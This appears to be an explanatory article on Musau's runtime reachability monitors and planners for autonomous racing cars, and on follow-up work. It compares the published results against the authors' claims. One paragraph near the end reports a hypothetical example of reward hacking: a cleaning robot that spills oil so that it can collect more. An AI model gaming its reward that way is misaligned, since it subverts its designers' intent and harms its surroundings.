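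Finally, Bak and colleagues designed their method for a system in which both the safety controller and the switching logic are verified, but Musau's team did not verify their safety controller. They chose a gap-following controller because it was simple and good at avoiding collisions. Musau says that the algorithm has provable guarantees but the architecture as a whole does not. The car could get into a position from which every possible path ends in a crash, and the monitor would then switch to a safety controller that could not prevent the crash.

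A simpler safety controller, which braked while holding the last approved steering angle, might have been easier to verify. In Musau's equations, the steering angle alone determines the curve that the car follows, so the car would stay on a path that the monitor had already checked, provided it could stop before the end of that path. However, it would keep stopping in the middle of a race.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a follow-up to their 2025 study, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues verified the safety controller in advance. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path. Before it sets off, a computer takes about 100 minutes per version of the safety controller to work out the states from which that version is certain to bring the robot back. While the robot is moving, the monitor only has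 to check whether the robot's predicted state is one of these.

This check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available. Musau's calculation averaged about 5 to 11 milliseconds on the real car, although his computer was less powerful. The robot's neural network, which had learned by copying a human driver, needed only about one brief intervention per run in three runs on an urban test track. But the robot was following a path with a metre to spare on each side, which is much easier than racing between walls less than a metre apart.

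The proof held in 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as the equations predicted and the team reversed its steering for three seconds. On the real robot, with similar faults, looking one control period ahead was not enough, and in one test the robot strayed more than 11 m from its path. When the monitor looked ten periods ahead and could switch between two safety controllers, there were still three violations. There were none when it looked fifteen periods, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Jäger and colleagues found this figure by trial and error, and suggest replacing it with a proven one by including wheel slip and motor delays in the calculations they do beforehand.

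## Moving obstacles, uncertainty and the limits Musau described

The first version of the monitor checked only for walls and cones, which don't move. A race also includes other cars, and the monitor has to predict where they will go. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues added this prediction in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) and tested how the monitor behaves when its model of the car is inexact. Chapter 5 of Musau's dissertation covers the same work.

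### Racing against other cars

Nobody can know in advance what another driver will do. Musau and his colleagues assumed that each opponent keeps its current speed and direction for the next second. If an opponent is at (x, y) and moving at p m/s in the x direction and q m/s in the y direction, its position after t seconds is then

(x + pt, y + qt).

The monitor encloses this path in boxes, as it does for its own car, and switches to the safety controller if the two sets overlap. The team also assumed that the monitor has access to every opponent's position and speed.

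The team's check counts boxes as overlapping even if the two cars would be in the same place at different times. Suppose the car is travelling at 1 m/s on a straight, 0.8 m behind an opponent travelling at 0.5 m/s. After a second, the cars would still be 0.3 m apart. But the car's boxes extend 1 m ahead, past the opponent's current position, so the monitor intervenes. This caution also protects the car if the opponent stops suddenly, but not if the opponent swerves into its path.

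The team tested three controllers in simulation, with two or three cars on the track. The first was a path follower, which keeps to the centre line and ignores obstacles. The second was a neural network that had learned to copy the path follower using camera images. The third was a gap follower, a program that steers towards the widest opening and had won an F1/10 race in 2019. Each controller drove at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles, for five one-minute runs per setting. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s. Adding up the settings gives these numbers of runs with a collision:

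| Controller | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor clearly helped the first two controllers. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but their figures show an increase. With the monitor, the gap follower collided ten times, all at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of cars, a setting in which it had not crashed without the monitor.

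They don't explain this. One possible cause is the safety controller, a slower gap follower that drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within 0.5 m. In those ten runs the monitor approved only about 17% of the original controller's commands, so the safety controller was probably driving most of the time, and a faster opponent may have run into the car. But there were no collisions at the same speed with one more car on the track, so this can't be the whole explanation.

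In later runs, the team eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the safety controller then had to drive much more of the time. Even a long prediction can't rule out every crash, because another car may swerve when it is already too late to avoid it. To prevent such situations, the monitor would have to predict all the cars' movements for an unlimited time, which is not feasible.

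### Allowing for an inexact model

If the constants in the monitor's equations are wrong, the real car may leave the predicted boxes. The monitor can allow for this by using a range of values for each constant, which makes the boxes larger.

The constant cₘ, for example, determines the speed at which the car settles for a given throttle setting. Suppose that the car is moving at 1 m/s, with the throttle set to hold that speed, but that cₘ may be up to 20% higher or lower than the estimate. Solving the speed equation gives the distance travelled after t seconds as

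t ± 0.2 × [t − (1 − e^(−cₐt))/cₐ] metres.

For the simulated car, cₐ is about 1.96. The car will have travelled between 0.89 and 1.11 m after one second, and between 1.70 and 2.30 m after two. Doubling the prediction time makes the range 2.7 times as wide, so a monitor that predicts further ahead needs a more accurate model.

Musau and his colleagues ran more than 6,000 one-minute simulations to measure these effects. The monitor had the car's exact position in one set and estimated it with a particle filter in another. A particle filter is a program that keeps many guesses of the car's position and refines them with sensor readings. The monitor checked every guess, which is more cautious than checking their average. The table shows the percentage of time the camera network drove and the size of the predicted region.

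| Uncertainty in the constants | Network driving, exact position | Region size | Network driving, estimated position | Region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 2.9 | 77 | 10 |
| 10% | 80 | 7.5 | 73 | 16 |
| 20% | 63 | 15 | 58 | 24 |
| 30% | 45 | 24 | 42 | 34 |
| 40% | 37 | 39 | 18 | 592 |
| 45% | 38 | 48 | 2 | 2,443 |

The region size is the sum of the areas of all the boxes, many of which overlap, so only its growth is meaningful. With an exact position, the region grows more slowly than the exponential rate Musau describes, since each extra five percentage points of uncertainty multiplies it by about 1.7 at first but only by about 1.2 at the end. With an estimated position, the region grows steadily up to 35% uncertainty and then suddenly becomes about 15 times as large. By 45%, the network hardly drives.

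When the car's position was known exactly, uncertainty of up to about 15% in the car's constants made little difference to how much the network drove. This is encouraging for a car whose constants engineers can measure well. But the team reported only how cautious the monitor became, not whether the wider ranges prevented any collisions.

Uncertainty about the opponents' positions and speeds mattered less, because it has an effect only when another car is close. The cars were seldom close for long, since the safety controller drove for at least 1.5 seconds after each alarm.

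### A controller that plans a safe path

A monitor can only accept or reject another controller's commands. In the sixth chapter of his dissertation, Musau describes a controller that uses the same predictions to choose its own path.

First, a simpler program, either the path follower or the gap follower, picks a target point ahead of the car. The controller then collects the obstacles that the lidar can see and predicts the region each opponent could occupy. Next, it looks for straight lines that have obstacles on one side and both the car and its target on the other. In symbols, a line consists of the points p where a·p = b, and the controller chooses a and b so that

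a·p ≥ b for the obstacle points assigned to that line, and a·p ≤ b for the car and the target.

Suppose the track is straight, with walls 1 m to either side of the car, and an opponent ahead will occupy a region between 0.2 and 0.6 m to the left. A line parallel to the track and 0.2 m to the left separates the car from both the opponent and the left wall. A second line runs along the right wall. These lines exclude some free space in front of and behind the opponent, but the strip between them is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in the strip stays inside it.

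Finally, the controller searches for the best series of steering and throttle commands that keeps the car inside this region. This is model-predictive control, a standard method in which a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead and keeps revising the plan as the machine moves. At each step of the plan, Musau's version minimises

(distance from target)² − throttle + a penalty for abrupt changes in steering or throttle.

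The search is easier in a convex region because the solver is less likely to get stuck on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. However, the equations for a turning car are nonlinear, so the solver still isn't guaranteed to find the best path.

Musau compared this planner with the path follower and the gap follower driving alone, and with a simpler version of the planner that took its two lines from the track walls. All the races were simulated, and the planner had 30 one-minute runs in each setting. This table shows the percentage of runs without a collision. For the two planners, it shows the better result from the two ways of choosing a target.

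| Race | Planner | Simpler planner | Gap follower | Path follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, two cars | 13 | 47 | 38 | 100 |
| Walker, two cars | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Barca, two cars | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Porto, three cars | 30 | 17 | 28 | 70 |
| Walker, three cars | 0 | 50 | 2 | 88 |
| Barca, three cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner avoided a collision in only 14 of 480 runs across all its settings. Its best result in two-car races was four runs out of 30 (13.33%), while the path follower had a perfect record on two of the three tracks. When Musau added fixed or moving obstacles on Porto, the planner crashed in every run, although no other method managed more than 13% there either.

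Musau nevertheless concludes that the experiments "demonstrated the efficacy of this approach". They show that the software could run in a simulated race, but not that it could avoid collisions, because the path follower, which has no obstacle avoidance, was at least as safe in every race.

In a later paper on the method, *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing*, Bogomolov, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2023), including Musau, repeat the dissertation's figures for Porto, the planner's best track, and leave out the other two tracks. They suggest that the planner "can increase autonomous vehicle safety" compared with the simpler version, especially with more opponents. Only one of their four comparisons supports this. In the three-car race where both versions took their targets from the path follower, the planner avoided a collision in nine of 30 runs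 and the simpler version in five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They attribute the poor results partly to the planner choosing its speed badly in corners, which a better formula for scoring paths might fix, and partly to counting every collision against the planner, even when an opponent hit it from behind. Opponents probably hit it from behind often. In some settings, the planner's car averaged 0.00 m/s and the race ended after about five and a half seconds. The car can hardly have driven into anything at that speed, though failing to move is also a failure in a race.

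Slow calculation may be another cause, although Bogomolov and colleagues do not say so. In a separate test with one opponent, finding the lines took 0.18 seconds on average. At the opponents' average speed of about 5 m/s in the two-car races on Porto, they would have moved 0.9 m in that time. The simpler version took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The slower method gave the car only about 5% more room, measured by the largest circle that fits between the lines.

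The 2023 paper also introduces a faster way of finding the lines. In the same test, it took about 0.02 seconds and gave 20% more room than the simpler version. With two opponents the gain was only 2%, and on an empty Porto track it gave less room. The team did not race with the new method. Both versions of the work assume perfect knowledge of every car's position and speed, and neither includes tests on a real car.

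### Musau on the limits of his methods

Musau presented his research to roboticists in a talk at ROS World 2021, *Towards Assured Autonomy with ROS*, and discussed it on The Construct's ROS Developers Podcast. In 2022 he joined speakers from two self-driving vehicle companies on a PAVEcast panel about the role of AI in the field, *AI For AVs*. The published descriptions of these events give the topics but do not quote him. He explains his views most fully in the seventh chapter of his dissertation.

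Musau writes that formal methods are no "magic bullet", because people can make mistakes when modelling a system or specifying its correct behaviour. People also write the verification tools, so he thinks the tools need checking too.

Musau's monitor calculates forward from the car's current state, which he considers practical only for short periods. Over a longer time, an opponent could be in so many places that avoiding all of them leaves the car little room. The calculation does not account for the real car's ability to see which way the opponent went and react, a criticism Musau takes from work by Karen Leung and colleagues.

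Engineers can instead calculate backwards, starting from the states in which two cars touch and finding every earlier state from which no steering or braking could prevent a collision. The car then only has to stay out of those states, which usually leaves it more freedom. But the calculation is so slow that engineers often do it in advance and store the answers in a table. Musau knew of no backward method that was strictly guaranteed to finish on time. He says such a method could have made his monitor less cautious, and lists not testing this as a limitation of the dissertation.

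He also regrets that he gave ranges for uncertain quantities without probabilities. He thinks such ranges need probabilities to be meaningful, but notes that the probabilities are hard to estimate. A range is enough for a worst-case proof if it contains the true value. But without probabilities, nobody can say how likely the extreme values are, or whether a real car needs a range of 10% or 40%.

Another limitation is that his neural networks steered the car. Most advanced self-driving systems at the time used machine learning to recognise objects and predict behaviour, and left the steering to conventional programs. Musau chose the simpler arrangement to make verification easier. He also assumed that the ROS software worked correctly.

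Much of the rest of the chapter summarises other people's work, especially that of Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who argue that some tasks, such as human perception, are almost impossible to specify exactly. Engineers can instead require the whole vehicle to keep a safe distance from obstacles, but they must then analyse the whole vehicle. A yes-or-no requirement may also be too crude. An underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, for example, must get close enough to inspect it without hitting anything, so its designers need a way to weigh progress against risk.

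Scale is a further problem, since there are about 10⁷²² possible colour images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Formal methods are also hard to learn. Musau cites a 2020 survey of more than 130 experts in the field, in which 63.8% said that the steep learning curve limited the methods' use in industry.

Musau also notes that a network trained on images from clear weather may fail in bad weather even though its reported confidence stays high. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar conditions, but it may raise too many false alarms, and they still have to decide what the vehicle should do after a real one. If a system keeps learning while in use, a proof about the original network may no longer apply. Musau and his colleagues suggest that their monitor could supervise such a system with few changes, but they had not tried this.

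Musau's discussion of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, mainly reports the work of Dario Amodei and colleagues. His example is a robot that is rewarded for each unit of spilled oil it collects, and so might spill more oil to clean it up. He calls this a challenging and general problem but treats it as outside the scope of his research, along with the related problem of a robot that does its job but damages its surroundings.

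Musau ends his survey of open problems with security, explainability, fairness and the prevention of abuse. He adds his own view that autonomous systems must not worsen inequality or "contribute to the further marginalization of marginalized communities". He doesn't say how engineers or governments should prevent this.
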